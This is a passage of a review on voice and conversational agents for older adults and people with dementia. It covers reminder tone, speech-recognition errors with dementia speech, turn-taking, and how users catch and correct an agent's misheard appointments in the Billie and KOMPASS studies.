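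Participants also complained about the lack of personal attention. One called the answers "very stereotypical", and two wanted exercises adapted to the individual. Some asked what GRACE offered beyond an assistant like Siri, much as people in the Paris Living Lab had asked what Kompaï offered beyond a computer.

Participants may have given higher scores out of politeness. Vinay and colleagues tried to limit this bias with anonymous questionnaires and student interviewers from outside the team, but they accept that some of it may remain.

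### How human an agent should look and sound

Participants disagreed about GRACE's looks and voice. Some thought it "cute" and its voice pleasant, while others found the voice "too technical" or its pitch disturbing. One wanted a human face, or perhaps a photo of a grandson. Another missed a human connection and asked for more open conversation, but thought a more lifelike GRACE should make clear that it isn't human.

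That last participant had separate preferences for how an agent communicates and how it looks, although "humanlike" is often used for both. An agent can communicate like a person, by following what someone has said and responding to it, without looking like one. Tsiourti and colleagues also found that people wanted humanlike communication but disagreed about humanlike looks. Ami Chat similarly combines colloquial speech with a cartoon face, but the Singapore studies can't show whether the cartoon helped because they didn't compare it with a photographic version.

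Rüth and Eifler compared versions in an experiment, and the more humanlike social chatbots got slightly higher ratings for intention to use, a statistically significant difference. This result and the Singapore result could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The experiment measured the whole effect of a more humanlike appearance, including any extra closeness it brought, while the Singapore analysis measured the effect apart from closeness. The experiment also concerned potential users in general, and older people may react differently. Rüth and Eifler consider other things more important than humanlikeness.

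Evidence about particular features is weaker. After an earlier trial with younger adults, the GRACE team changed the robot's colour from grey to yellow, and the next trial got better results. But the team had also added a new game, a German script and a light to show when GRACE was listening, and the new participants were older. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

### Warm and blunt reminders

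Manner is easier to test than looks, because researchers can change a message's wording while keeping its facts the same. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) did this in *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* with 70 US adults aged 60 to 83. Their assistant, Robin, is fictional, unlike the agent of the same name that Zubatiy and colleagues put in people's homes. Participants saw storyboards and played recordings in which Robin gave a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained it. Half heard a warm, polite Robin and half a blunt one.

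*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a larger paper by the same researchers, gives two versions of a reminder to take out the rubbish. In both, Robin mentions that the user prefers to do it on Thursday mornings and that it is now Thursday morning. The warm Robin ends with "I thought a reminder now might be helpful", and the blunt one with "so take it out now".

The median intention to adopt Robin was 5.75 out of 7 for the warm version and 5.25 for the blunt one. Based on the effect size in the larger paper, a randomly chosen participant who heard the warm Robin would have a higher intention than one who heard the blunt Robin about 66 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The true figure could plausibly be from 53 to 78 per cent. Participants also found the warm Robin more likeable, trustworthy and empathetic, but no more intelligent.

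Participants rated the blunt Robin 3.2 out of 5 for agreeableness and the warm one 4.2. The blunt version wasn't especially hostile, but some participants still complained of "unnecessary digs". People who themselves scored higher for agreeableness on a short personality test were less willing to adopt the blunt version (a correlation of −0.42). Personality made no detectable difference to ratings of the warm version, so warmth looks like the safer default.

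Warmth may matter less in an emergency. For routine reminders, the warm Robin did significantly better on six of the seven measures. For alerts, it did significantly better on only three, including intention to adopt. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people care more about clarity when there is danger. This is plausible, but the warm Robin's lead could be significant in one situation and not in the other just by chance. The larger paper makes the same statistical point when comparing other results.

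The larger paper, with 140 participants, doesn't independently confirm the finding about warmth. Its effect sizes for warmth are about 1.16 times those in the smaller paper on all seven measures, which almost certainly means that both papers analysed the same 70 people with slightly different formulas. The other 70 participants heard either a talkative, enthusiastic Robin or a terse, reserved one, and this made no detectable difference to their intention to adopt it. Asking designers for a "friendly" agent therefore needs some care, since consideration seems to help, though exuberance doesn't seem to.

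*Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023) found that a voice assistant's agreeableness affected trust and acceptance, especially among older adults. It also cites an experiment in which older adults rated a voice assistant as more pleasant to talk to when the assistant itself asked them than when a human did, while younger adults showed no such difference. This is a reason to be careful with high ratings, since some older people may be polite to the assistant as well as to the researcher.

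Another problem is that the storyboards show Robin helping Arthur, an older man who lives alone. Participants may have judged whether Robin would suit Arthur rather than themselves, as with the fictional person in the Bielefeld focus group. The participants also came from an online research panel, and 118 of the 140 had more than a little experience with voice assistants. They heard all sixteen explanations in about half an hour, which is unlike hearing one or two a day for months. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* cites a study in which older people's preferences among assistant personalities differed between short laboratory sessions and longer use at home.

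None of these trials set out to recruit people with cognitive impairment. Vinay and colleagues plan to start with healthy younger adults, then move to healthy older adults, people involved in dementia care, and finally people with early dementia. They chose this order for safety, which is reasonable, but it means that people without impairment shape the voice, pace and wording first, and their preferences may not carry over to people with dementia. For example, the warm explanation about the rubbish leaves out the instruction to take it out, because that was in the reminder before it. Someone who has forgotten the reminder by the end of the explanation might be better served by the blunt version.

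## Why agents mishear and interrupt these users

Some people who tried GRACE complained that it was slow and misunderstood them, and a warm manner helps little if the agent sets the wrong reminder. This problem doesn't appear in Wizard-of-Oz studies because a person does the listening. A working voice agent needs software to turn speech into text and detect when the speaker has finished. This software tends to do both tasks less well with older and impaired speakers.

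### From microphone to text

Suppose Ruth says, "Alexa, turn on the bedroom light". The smart speaker first has to detect the wake word, "Alexa", or nothing else happens. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software then turns what she said into text.

*Decoding while Adapting* (2026) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser, turns speech into text. Whisper first converts the sound into a chart of how much energy it has at each frequency over time. An encoder condenses the chart, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, using both the sound and the words it has already written. A program or an LLM then uses the text to work out what Ruth wants.

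*GigaSpeechBench* (2026) notes that older people may speak more quietly and slowly and that their voices change, which can interfere with speech recognition. Dementia adds hesitations, restarts and long pauses, and can make the wake word hard to say.

Researchers usually measure the result by word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If the software transcribes Ruth's command as "Alexa, turn on the bathroom", it has substituted "bathroom" for "bedroom" and deleted "light". That makes two errors in six words, or 33 per cent. Inserted words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100 per cent. WER treats all words alike, so losing "the" would count as much as losing "bedroom", although Ruth would probably still get her light without "the". WER therefore measures the accuracy of the transcript, which is related to, but not the same as, whether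 the agent does the right thing.

### Dementia and commands read aloud

Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Alexa over Zoom. Thirty were cognitively normal, 28 had MCI and 25 had dementia. They all read the same list, from "Alexa, what time is it?" to reminders about laundry and birthdays. The researchers transcribed the recordings with two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper, "small" and "medium", so the study doesn't show how often Alexa itself misheard anyone.

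The average word error rate was about 12 per cent for the cognitively normal group, 14 per cent for the group with mild cognitive impairment and 32 per cent for the dementia group. The people with dementia were about seven years older on average, but after adjustment for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants, their error rate was still 14 percentage points higher than the cognitively normal group's.

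The medium model made fewer errors for everyone, and errors fell most for people with dementia. Assuming the usual statistical coding, the published coefficients imply an adjusted gap between them and the other speakers of about 22 points with the small model and 6 with the medium one. Both models can run on a laptop, so some of the disadvantage comes from the developer's choice of software rather than the speaker.

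The gap also depended on the type of command. By the same arithmetic, it was about 25 points for controlling devices, 12 for questions and only 5 for reminders, which are what most health agents need. Part of the reason may be that a single mistake raises the WER more in a short command. It gives a WER of 50 per cent in "Alexa, pause" but 12.5 per cent in "Alexa, remember my daughter's birthday is June first".

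The MCI group did not differ significantly from the cognitively normal group. This conflicts with an earlier analysis of the same recordings, which reported 27 per cent for MCI and 22 per cent for normal cognition but didn't test the difference statistically. Cohn and colleagues point out that people were placed in the MCI group by their score on a short memory and thinking test, without a clinical diagnosis. Some people in that group may not have had MCI.

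### What the voices had in common

Cohn and colleagues also measured the sound of each recording and found that people with dementia spoke more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch than the cognitively normal group. Their voices also had more shimmer, which is variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. Quieter speech and more shimmer were each associated with more recognition errors, but speaking rate did not predict errors overall.

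In these recordings, the dementia group had a lower pause ratio, meaning that silence took up a smaller share of each recording, whereas earlier studies found that people with cognitive impairment pause more. Recordings with a lower pause ratio also had more errors. (The paper's discussion reverses this relationship at one point, but its results and statistical tables agree with each other.) Cohn and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, that the wake word may explain the lower ratio. Most people pause after "Alexa", but the people with dementia may have run it into the command.

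None of these features had a large effect. Someone who was one standard deviation worse on all three of loudness, shimmer and pause ratio would have a word error rate about 4 points higher. The analysis also left out diagnosis, so it can't show how much of the dementia gap these features explain. Loudness may partly reflect how far each person sat from the computer.

### Speech that people make up as they go

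Reading aloud is easier for someone with dementia than speaking spontaneously, because the reader doesn't have to find words, plan a sentence or remember the request. The researchers also excluded recordings in which people strayed from the task, along with four people with severe impairment, some of whom couldn't finish the sentences. For that reason, they call their figures a conservative estimate.

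Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, compared reading with freer speech in the same groups of people. They recorded 208 German speakers at nine memory clinics, 83 of them healthy, 59 with MCI linked to Alzheimer's disease and 66 with dementia. Participants read a short story aloud, retold it later from memory, described a picture and named as many animals as they could in a minute. The table gives the average WER, in per cent, for Whisper's large version.

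| Task | Healthy | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story | 5.0 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| Describing a picture | 7.6 | 10.5 | 18.5 |
| Retelling the story | 10.8 | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Naming animals | 13.9 | 21.6 | 18.9 |

In Braun and colleagues' study, speech recognition did make more errors with the MCI group than with the healthy group, even when participants read aloud. These participants had clinical diagnoses, which supports the suspicion that the American MCI group was too mixed. But Braun and colleagues don't report significance tests for the differences, and the two studies used different languages and texts. They also describe the rise in errors from healthy to MCI to dementia as consistent, but Whisper made more errors with the MCI group than with the dementia group when people named animals.

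Dropped hesitations can't account for the gaps in the table. They could raise the WER in free speech, but Braun and colleagues removed fillers such as "um" before they counted errors. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that Whisper tends to drop hesitations when it transcribes older people's spontaneous speech. That would do little harm to a request for a reminder, but a screening tool might need the hesitations as evidence.

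Other recent recognisers haven't solved the problem. The German team also tested Nvidia's Parakeet, which did slightly better than Whisper when people with dementia read aloud (14.0 per cent) but much worse when they retold the story (37.4 per cent). *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested newer commercial systems on dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o got fewer than 1 per cent of words wrong in mild cases but about 60 per cent in the most severe. These figures don't apply to dementia, which is a different condition, but they show that a system that does well with mild impairment may do badly with severe impairment.

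### When a pause looks like an ending

A voice agent can transcribe every word correctly and still fail if it stops listening halfway through a request. It has to decide when the speaker has finished, which engineers call end-of-turn detection. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence. If Ruth says "Remind me to take my" and pauses longer than that to think of the name of the pill, the agent responds to half a sentence.

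People predict when a speaker will finish rather than relying on silence alone. *Turn-Taking in Human Communicative Interaction* (Holler et al., 2016) puts the usual gap between speakers at 100 to 300 milliseconds, while preparing even one word takes at least 600, so listeners must start preparing before the turn ends. They evidently don't base this prediction on how long the other person has been talking. *The Duration of a Turn Cannot be Used to Predict When It Ends* (Threlkeld and de Ruiter, 2022) reports that elapsed time, word count and syllable count all failed to predict when a turn would end.

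Silence is a poor cue that someone has finished speaking, because pauses within a turn are on average longer than the gaps between turns (Addlesee and Eshghi, 2024, *You have interrupted me again!*). People with dementia pause longer and more often. Pauses also tend to come just before names, which are often the words the agent most needs.

Waiting longer reduces interruptions but delays every reply. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that, in Turkish speech, an agent with a fixed waiting time would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than a tenth of speakers' pauses. A model that also used the speaker's words shortened the wait by about a tenth of a second.

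Newer agents often use both silence and wording to decide when to speak. In *TASTE2* (2026), a tenth of a second of silence triggers a check, and a language model then estimates whether the words so far make a finished turn. If the turn seems unfinished, the agent stays quiet. *TurnBench* (2026) compared many detectors and found that those relying on sound alone tended to respond too soon, while those that used language were better at waiting through pauses.

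This should help with "Remind me to take my", which is clearly unfinished. It may help less with a speaker who pauses after a complete sentence and then corrects it, or who forgets what they were saying and never finishes. No fixed waiting time would suit everyone. Kopp and colleagues report that when 44 people entered appointments with a later version of Billie, some of the cognitively impaired adults hesitated for up to tens of seconds in isolated instances. Few users would tolerate an agent that waited that long after every remark.

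### How silence makes people talk longer

Waiting can also cause trouble of its own. Cyra and Pitsch (2017), in *Dealing with 'Long Turns' Produced by Users of an Assistive System*, studied people entering appointments with Billie while a hidden wizard controlled it. They examined one older person's entry pause by pause:

1. The person looked at the calendar and said "on Monday". Neither Billie nor the calendar reacted.
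2. The person added "from ten to twelve", waited 1.2 seconds and said that this was for preparing lunch. That was enough for an appointment, but there was still no reaction.
3. After a quarter of a second, the person added going out for lunch at twelve, which was a second appointment.
4. About four seconds passed, during which the person looked from the calendar to Billie. The person had just begun to say something else when Billie repeated the first appointment.

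The person spoke in short, orderly utterances, stopping after each one and adding more when they saw no sign that the system had registered it. A computer would record the whole series as one long, confusing utterance. Cyra and Pitsch argue that the user and the system produce such long turns together.

Five older participants produced 60 turns of more than four seconds, 49 of them while entering appointments. In 42 of those 49, people added details to the same appointment or started a related one. In the other seven they did something else, such as complaining to Billie that they had already said it three times. So most long turns contain useful information, but a program has to work out which time belongs to which event. In an earlier study with an autonomous version, the system overwrote details that the user had already confirmed.

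Five people are too few to show how common this is, and the wizard had deliberately introduced errors into some of the tasks. The researchers also didn't compare a responsive Billie with an unresponsive one. Still, the close timing in the example makes their explanation plausible. It also suggests that the agent could address the problem without talking sooner, by immediately showing what it has heard, for instance by highlighting Monday on the calendar.

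Sometimes the agent has to interrupt. In *Dealing with long utterances* (2017), Cyra and Pitsch describe how the human controlling the agent (the "wizard") handled such turns, and note that this took precise timing that is hard to build into a machine.

### Asking for the missing word

When an agent has cut someone off, Addlesee and Eshghi propose that it ask a short question that picks up where the sentence broke off, so the person doesn't have to start again. They call this an incremental clarification request. If someone has got as far as "Who was the father of", the agent might ask "Sorry, of who?", and the person would only need to add "Queen Elizabeth II".

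To test the idea, they took complete questions and cut off the final name, where a person with word-finding trouble would be likely to pause. This gave them 21,000 interrupted questions. Their system had to work out what was missing, accept the rest and combine the two parts. It answered 45.63 per cent of the test questions correctly, against 46.40 per cent when a similar system got the whole question at once. Having a model guess the ending worked much worse, at 15.45 per cent. It completed "Who wrote" with *The Great Gatsby* when the question was about Harry Potter. (Even with complete questions the system failed more than half the time, but the interruption itself cost very little.)

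The researchers also tested whether LLMs could ask the clarifying question. Without examples, GPT-4 rarely continued the broken sentence as a person might. Given a few examples, it chose, about 98 per cent of the time, a question word (such as "who" or "where") that at least one human had also chosen.

These tests used text and included no people with dementia. They also assume that the speaker can supply the missing word when asked, but someone who stopped because they couldn't recall a name may not recall it any faster while a machine waits for an answer. Addlesee and Eshghi say only a user study can show whether the method helps, and they planned one with patients in a hospital memory clinic.

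### Agents that listen while they speak

Older voice assistants take strict turns. Newer "full-duplex" agents keep listening while they talk, so a user can interrupt them. They can also handle backchannels, sounds such as "mm-hm" that show someone is listening. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) used GPT-Live-1, a commercial model, to simulate a user. The model itself controls when it responds, interrupts or backchannels.

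Backchannels, short acknowledgements such as "mm-hm", could help both when Ruth is speaking and when the agent is. If the agent said "mm-hm" when she paused after "on Monday", she would know it had heard her and that she could keep speaking. *RESPOND* (2026) cites a study in which backchannels from an agent improved older adults' engagement in sensitive screening conversations. If Ruth murmured "yes" while the agent read out her appointments, it should keep reading.

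Current systems don't reliably tell interruptions from backchannels, because the two are indistinguishable when someone starts to make a sound. In *TurnBench*, one of OpenAI's detection modes mistook 46 per cent of backchannels for interruptions. Systems that waited about a second made that mistake with only 5 to 11 per cent of backchannels and caught 87 to 95 per cent of real interruptions. But during that second the agent keeps talking over the user, which is a problem when someone is trying to correct a dose.

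*CounselPlex* (2026) presents a counselling model that interrupted about 7 per cent of pauses in artificial speech and 21 per cent in natural conversation, the lowest rates among the systems compared. But it took about a second to answer and produced no backchannels. If Cyra and Pitsch are right, people may keep adding to what they have said when an agent waits silently.

An agent might also save a provisional detail just because a long silence followed it. A calendar agent, for example, could save a date that the user was about to correct. *DuplexLedger* (2026) tests whether agents avoid this mistake. These are general tests of voice agents, though, not trials with people who have dementia.

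### Early errors and possible remedies

Mishearing may affect acceptance most when people first use an agent. Cohn and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered errors early were less likely to use a system, even if it later improved. Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) also write, in the literature review of *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, that breakdowns can affect acceptance disproportionately while people are learning.

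This is a plausible reason to get speech recognition right before installing an agent, but the evidence is indirect. Cohn and colleagues didn't measure use, and one of the two studies they cite was about infrequent users of voice assistants, not people with cognitive impairment. Someone with dementia may forget that the first week went badly, or may remember only that the agent was annoying.

One remedy is to adapt the recogniser to the speaker. Cohn and colleagues suggest training it first on speech from people with dementia, then having each user read a few phrases at setup and periodically afterwards, because speech changes as the condition progresses. *WildElder* (2025) found that extra training on older Chinese speakers improved every recogniser tested, and generally helped the smaller ones most. But *Decoding while Adapting*, which adjusted Whisper to each older speaker during use,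 cut WER by only 0.61 percentage points on English recordings from a dementia research collection. That is about one error fewer in every 160 words, which hardly anyone would notice.

Giving users more time to reply is easier. People who tried the interviewing agent of Breithaupt and colleagues valued its patience and the lack of time pressure. *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent for people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias that avoids strict time limits on replies. In a pilot, four women with mild to moderate impairment, aged 84 on average, used it to manage a to-do list and a calendar and to check their allergies. All four wanted it added to the care platform they already used. The pilot didn't test a version with a shorter wait, so it can't show whether the extra time helped. The team plans to make the timing adapt to the user.

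Cohn and colleagues recommend adding a button for people who struggle with the wake word. They also propose letting users or care partners check doubtful transcripts against the recordings later and correct them. The corrections would help train the recogniser, though they might come too late for the misheard request. The user would decide whether a care partner could listen to the recordings.

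## How misunderstandings are noticed and corrected in conversation

Any voice agent will sometimes mishear an appointment, and how much that matters depends on whether the user catches the mistake right away. Suppose Ruth asks for a reminder about her dentist appointment on Tuesday at ten, and the agent records the time as two. If it reads the time back and she corrects it, she loses only a moment. If she says "yes", or if the agent never reads the time back, she will probably miss the appointment.

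### Grounding and repair

Grounding is how two speakers establish that they have understood each other. *Is That Clear?* (2026) explains that they only need to understand each other well enough for their current purpose. For example, Ruth and the agent have to agree on Tuesday at ten o'clock, but not on which tooth hurts.

*Enabling robust and fluid spoken dialogue with cognitively impaired users* (Yaghoubzadeh and Kopp, 2017) lists five kinds of evidence that a listener has understood, taken from earlier research on conversation. From weakest to strongest, the evidence is that the listener keeps paying attention, makes a sensible next contribution ("Shall I remind you the evening before?"), acknowledges the remark, paraphrases or completes it, or repeats it word for word.

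Repetition is less reliable for a machine than its place in this list suggests, because people often correct a mistake by giving only the right detail. If Ruth answers "At ten", she is correcting an agent that asked "At two?" but agreeing with one that asked "At ten?" An agent that can't reliably tell "two" from "ten" therefore can't reliably tell whether she is correcting it or agreeing.

Repair is noticing and correcting a misunderstanding during a conversation. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes one important form of repair in three steps: one person says something, the other replies in a way that shows how they understood it, and the first person can then correct any misunderstanding. If a user asks an agent to save a time and it answers only "Done", the second step fails because the user can't tell what time it saved.

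*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, so needing repair doesn't mean that either speaker is impaired.

### Why correcting an agent takes effort

To catch the wrong time, Ruth has to keep "Tuesday at ten" in mind while the agent speaks, notice that what she hears is different, and object before the conversation moves on.

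Reduced working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) makes the first two steps harder, especially if the agent puts the day, time and event into one sentence. By the end of the sentence, Ruth may remember the dentist but not the hour she asked for, so "Tuesday at two" sounds reasonable. Someone whose attention wanders may remember the right hour but not notice when the agent says the wrong one.

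Even people who notice the mistake may struggle to object. *Helping the Helper* (2026) notes that MCI can make it much harder to put a question into words. *Cog-TiPRO* (2025), which looks for signs of MCI in commands to voice assistants, gives the example of someone who starts a correction and then returns to the original ("wake me at 7... uh 8... no, 7"). Another sign is persisting with a command after the system indicates that it failed. An LLM extracted these signs from the commands, so they illustrate the difficulty but don't show how common it is.

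Ruth may also know that her memory is poor. If so, she could reasonably trust the machine's answer over her own memory when the two differ.

### The 2013 Billie experiment

To test whether people catch an agent's mistakes, Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues had a wizard make Billie get some details wrong on purpose. The participants were the 11 adults with intellectual disability and the 6 older people without clinically relevant impairment.

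Each participant received seven cards, each with the day, time and name of an appointment, and a picture for people who couldn't read well. The researchers explained every card beforehand, and participants could look at the cards whenever they liked. The staff then left the room, except that one stayed with the disabled participants in case anyone panicked. Billie introduced itself and described two appointments already on the calendar. Participants then asked it to add the ones on their cards.

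Billie took down cards 1, 4 and 5 correctly. It got the time wrong on cards 2 and 7, and both the day and the time wrong on card 6. On card 3 it replaced the event with one that sounded similar. When participants objected, Billie changed the detail and asked again until they were satisfied.

Billie checked the appointments in one of two ways. Some participants heard a single summary, such as "So you will go shopping, Wednesday at 9?" Others heard the day, the time and the event separately and could respond to each. The calendar likewise showed the appointment all at once or one detail at a time. For card 7, however, Billie only asked "So I will enter it like this?", and participants in both conditions had to find the wrong time on the calendar themselves.

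| Result | Adults with intellectual disability | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired after one summary | 55% | 73.3% |
| Errors repaired after item-by-item checks | 86% | 85.7% |
| Errors spotted when shown only on the calendar | 66% | 100% |
| Average usability rating, summary (1 best, 6 worst) | 1.89 | 2.28 |
| Average usability rating, item by item | 1.31 | 2.0 |

All six older people completed the task. Ten of the eleven disabled adults entered appointments, although one stopped two cards early. The eleventh entered none, even after Billie asked repeatedly, and the researchers left this person out of the repair rates.

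For the disabled adults, the item-by-item checks caught far more errors, and the results varied less from person to person. But each condition had only five people, which Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues warn is too few for significance tests. The paper also gives an overall repair rate of 75 per cent for this group, although two equal groups at 55 and 86 per cent would average about 70. It doesn't explain the difference.

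The older group's results are weaker still. If each condition had three people, and each person encountered five wrong details, the gap between 73.3 and 85.7 per cent is about two errors.

A later summary offers some support for the idea that small pieces of information particularly help people with limited memory or attention. In *Socially Cooperative Behavior for Artificial Companions for Elderly and Cognitively Impaired People*, Yaghoubzadeh, Buschmeier and Kopp report that both user groups made the fewest errors with the smallest pieces, while a control group did just as well with three times as much information at once. They give no figures for the control group.

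Disabled participants caught 66 per cent of the errors that Billie entered in the calendar but didn't mention aloud, and only 55 per cent of those in a spoken summary. This doesn't mean that the agent should keep quiet, because the unspoken error always came last, when participants had had practice, and was a single wrong time. The 66 per cent figure also covers both conditions, including the participants who had been checking details one by one. In addition, Billie's question "like this?" was close to an instruction to look at the calendar.

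A more serious limitation is that participants had the right answer on a card in front of them, so they had to compare and object but hardly had to remember anything. At home, Ruth might have an appointment card from the dentist, but often she would have only her memory. She may remember her own dentist appointment better than an invented cooking class, though, because it matters more to her. The experiment shows that these users can correct an agent when they have something to check it against, but not how often they would do so from memory.

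### The price of extra questions

If an agent misheard 20 appointments and its users corrected errors at the same rates as the disabled adults, they would leave 9 wrong with a summary and about 3 wrong with item-by-item checks.

The agent cannot detect which appointments it has misheard, so it has to check every one. If it mishears one in five (an invented figure), 100 appointments will include 20 errors. Confirming each appointment with a single summary takes 100 questions, while checking the day, time and event separately takes 300. The extra 200 questions prevent about six wrong appointments, or one for every 33 questions. That seems worthwhile for a hospital visit, but perhaps not for a television programme.

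The participants apparently didn't mind the extra questions. The disabled adults rated the item-by-item version slightly better on average, and the older people's ratings hardly differed. But the participants had only seven appointments to enter, in a single session, and Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues leave open whether so much checking would bother people in long-term use.

### Looking from the card to the screen

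The researchers also studied video recordings to see how people noticed an error. In one recording, a disabled participant in the summary condition was entering a cooking class on Tuesday from 5 pm to 7 pm:

1. The participant read out the appointment, looking back and forth between the card and the screen, and then looked up at Billie.
2. After 1.6 seconds, Billie repeated the day and the class correctly but gave the time as 3 pm. (In German, the participant had said *siebzehn* and Billie said *fünfzehn*, which sound fairly similar.)
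3. The participant looked down at the card and then back at the screen.
4. The participant said "um no sorry", glanced at the card again and repeated the right hours.

After some apologies on both sides, Billie repeated the corrected appointment, and the participant checked the card once more before agreeing.

The participant's eye movements show the comparison, which an audio recording would have missed. An agent with an eye tracker could use this information. A "yes" is better evidence of agreement when the person has just looked from the card to the calendar than when they have looked at neither. Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues ask how an agent could recognise such moments, or prompt people to check when they haven't. The transcript is only one example, and it doesn't show how often people who look at the card still miss the error.

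### When the agent starts the repair

An agent can also start a repair itself by showing that it may not have understood. *A conversational virtual human as autonomous assistant* (Kramer, Yaghoubzadeh and colleagues, 2013) analysed how one cognitively impaired man dealt with Billie, an agent controlled by a human operator. He worked out what Billie could and couldn't do just by talking to it, and he began to mistrust its abilities once it started a repair.

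This is awkward for designers, because questions that help people catch the agent's errors also show them that it makes errors. But some mistrust may be useful, since someone who knows that Billie gets things wrong has good reason to check the next appointment more carefully. The finding comes from one man and doesn't show whether he became less willing to use Billie.

How an agent asks for a repair also matters. KOMPASS, the project that developed the later versions of Billie, began with a Wizard-of-Oz study in which the researchers deliberately caused several kinds of trouble. The 53 participants were 18 older people aged 67 to 92, 19 people with cognitive impairments and 16 students. In *Reprompts as Error Handling Strategy in Human-Agent-Dialog?*, Opfermann and Pitsch (2017) analysed one kind of trouble. Billie suggested a leisure activity and asked, "how about this Saturday", then asked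 the same question three more times, whatever the person answered.

The first repetition worked quite well, with people rephrasing or repeating their answer in 76 per cent of the 50 sessions analysed. Of the new wordings, 58 per cent were shorter, such as "yes" in place of "That's a good idea". Shorter answers are probably easier for a speech recogniser to handle.

Further repetitions caused trouble. One woman with a cognitive impairment first called Saturday a very good idea, and after the first repetition just said "good idea". After the second, she pointed out that she had already told Billie, and gave it permission to enter the appointment. After the third, she frowned, said "hey" and told Billie again. Other people rolled their eyes, drummed their fingers on the table, or skipped ahead and gave a time for the activity. Only one person abandoned the task out of frustration, but these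 were paid volunteers in a laboratory, and people at home might be less patient.

When an agent repeats a question, people can tell that something went wrong, but they have to guess whether they spoke too quietly, used the wrong words or gave the wrong kind of answer. Opfermann and Pitsch recommend that the agent repeat a question only once and then ask a narrower one, such as "Do you mean yes? Please say yes or no."

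The narrower question may be particularly useful for older and impaired people, who seldom simplified their answers to a single word such as "yes" on their own. After the third repetition, such answers made up 31 per cent of the students' rephrasings but 6 per cent in each of the other two groups. Opfermann and Pitsch also suggest that the agent treat "at three o'clock" as a yes, since people don't usually choose a time for something they have refused.

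### How flexdiam handles doubt and changes of topic

The later versions of Billie use a dialogue manager called flexdiam, the part of the agent that keeps track of the conversation and decides what to do next. When the speech recogniser can't tell which of two words someone said, flexdiam keeps both possibilities instead of choosing one immediately.

Yaghoubzadeh and Kopp, in *flexdiam*, give the example of a person who mispronounces the hour while making a Monday appointment, so that it could be heard as five or nine. Billie asks, "At nine o'clock, right?", and the person replies, "yes, I'll go shopping at nine". The reply confirms the time and names the event, so Billie doesn't need to ask what the event is.

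The program measures its doubt about each detail as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer, and Σ means adding the results for all answers. If only one answer is possible, H is 0. Two equally likely hours give an H of 1, while probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent give about 0.47. The choice of logarithm only changes the scale. In the shopping example, entropy for the time fell from 0.6 to 0.05 after the person's reply. A rule based on entropy determines whether Billie accepts a detail or asks about it, so Billie can limit its extra questions to doubtful details.

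This only works if the program can detect uncertainty. Speech recognisers supply confidence scores, but the researchers found that what counted as a normal score varied with the subject. They therefore made flexdiam treat competing answers as equally likely. This makes the program ask more questions, but it is less likely to accept a wrong answer as certain. It doesn't help if the recogniser offers only one answer and that answer is wrong, so Billie still presents the whole appointment and asks for agreement before saving it.

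Keeping the alternatives also helps when a correction fails. In one conversation, a user with impaired speech named a day that could have been either of two. The user rejected Billie's first guess, but the recogniser missed the correction that followed. Billie still switched to the other day because the rejection alone ruled out the first.

People don't always finish one subject before they start another, so flexdiam stores the conversation as branching topics. A new appointment is one branch, with its day, time and event as smaller branches. When a remark doesn't answer the current question, the program checks whether it fits the wider topic, another open topic or one the user might raise next. Ruth could ask about Friday while adding the dentist appointment, and the program would keep the unfinished entry open.

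A user may forget one topic, such as a visit to the dentist, while the agent is discussing another. Kopp and colleagues therefore want the agent to return to unfinished topics at a suitable moment and, if necessary, repeat what it and the user have already agreed. The agent should generally avoid initiating a change of subject, and should say so clearly when it has to. If a question fails, the agent should try a different approach, for example by saying that it hasn't understood or by asking a narrower question. Designers can also set flexdiam to use short summaries for some users and item-by-item checks for others.

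### The KOMPASS laboratory study

Yaghoubzadeh and Kopp tested this system with 44 people: 19 older adults aged about 75 or over, 15 cognitively impaired adults of working age and 10 students. Participants had to enter at least five appointments in an imaginary week, in whatever words they liked. Billie handled these conversations by itself, but an experimenter could make it suggest an activity or end the session. (The later home trial had no such helper.)

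Everyone entered the required number of appointments. The students averaged 10.4 appointments on the calendar, the older adults 8.5 and the impaired adults 8.9. These figures include up to two appointments that Billie had suggested. Older adults spent 15 per cent longer on each appointment than the students, and impaired adults 23 per cent longer. The older adults needed many remarks for their first appointments but fewer as they went on. Most of the impaired adults relied slightly more on Billie's questions.

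These results are encouraging for people whom many voice systems serve badly. However, they don't show how many appointments were correct, because participants could enter whatever they liked and the researchers had no list of right answers. They therefore also don't show whether flexdiam improved on the 2013 repair rates.

People may also agree to a poor result. In an earlier, smaller test of flexdiam, an older person asked for bingo on Wednesday at 4 pm, and Billie offered "Hiking". The person said, "No. BIN-GO", and added that it was a game. Billie then offered "Game", and the person accepted after a 1.5-second pause. That entry may be good enough for someone who will remember which game it was, but it could be nearly useless to someone who relies on the calendar because they forget things.

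In the study of 44 people, too, correcting the activity took up most of the time. The agent has only seven days to choose from, but an activity could be almost anything, and flexdiam used fairly simple rules to pick it out of the recogniser's guesses.

### When a scripted agent can't use a correction

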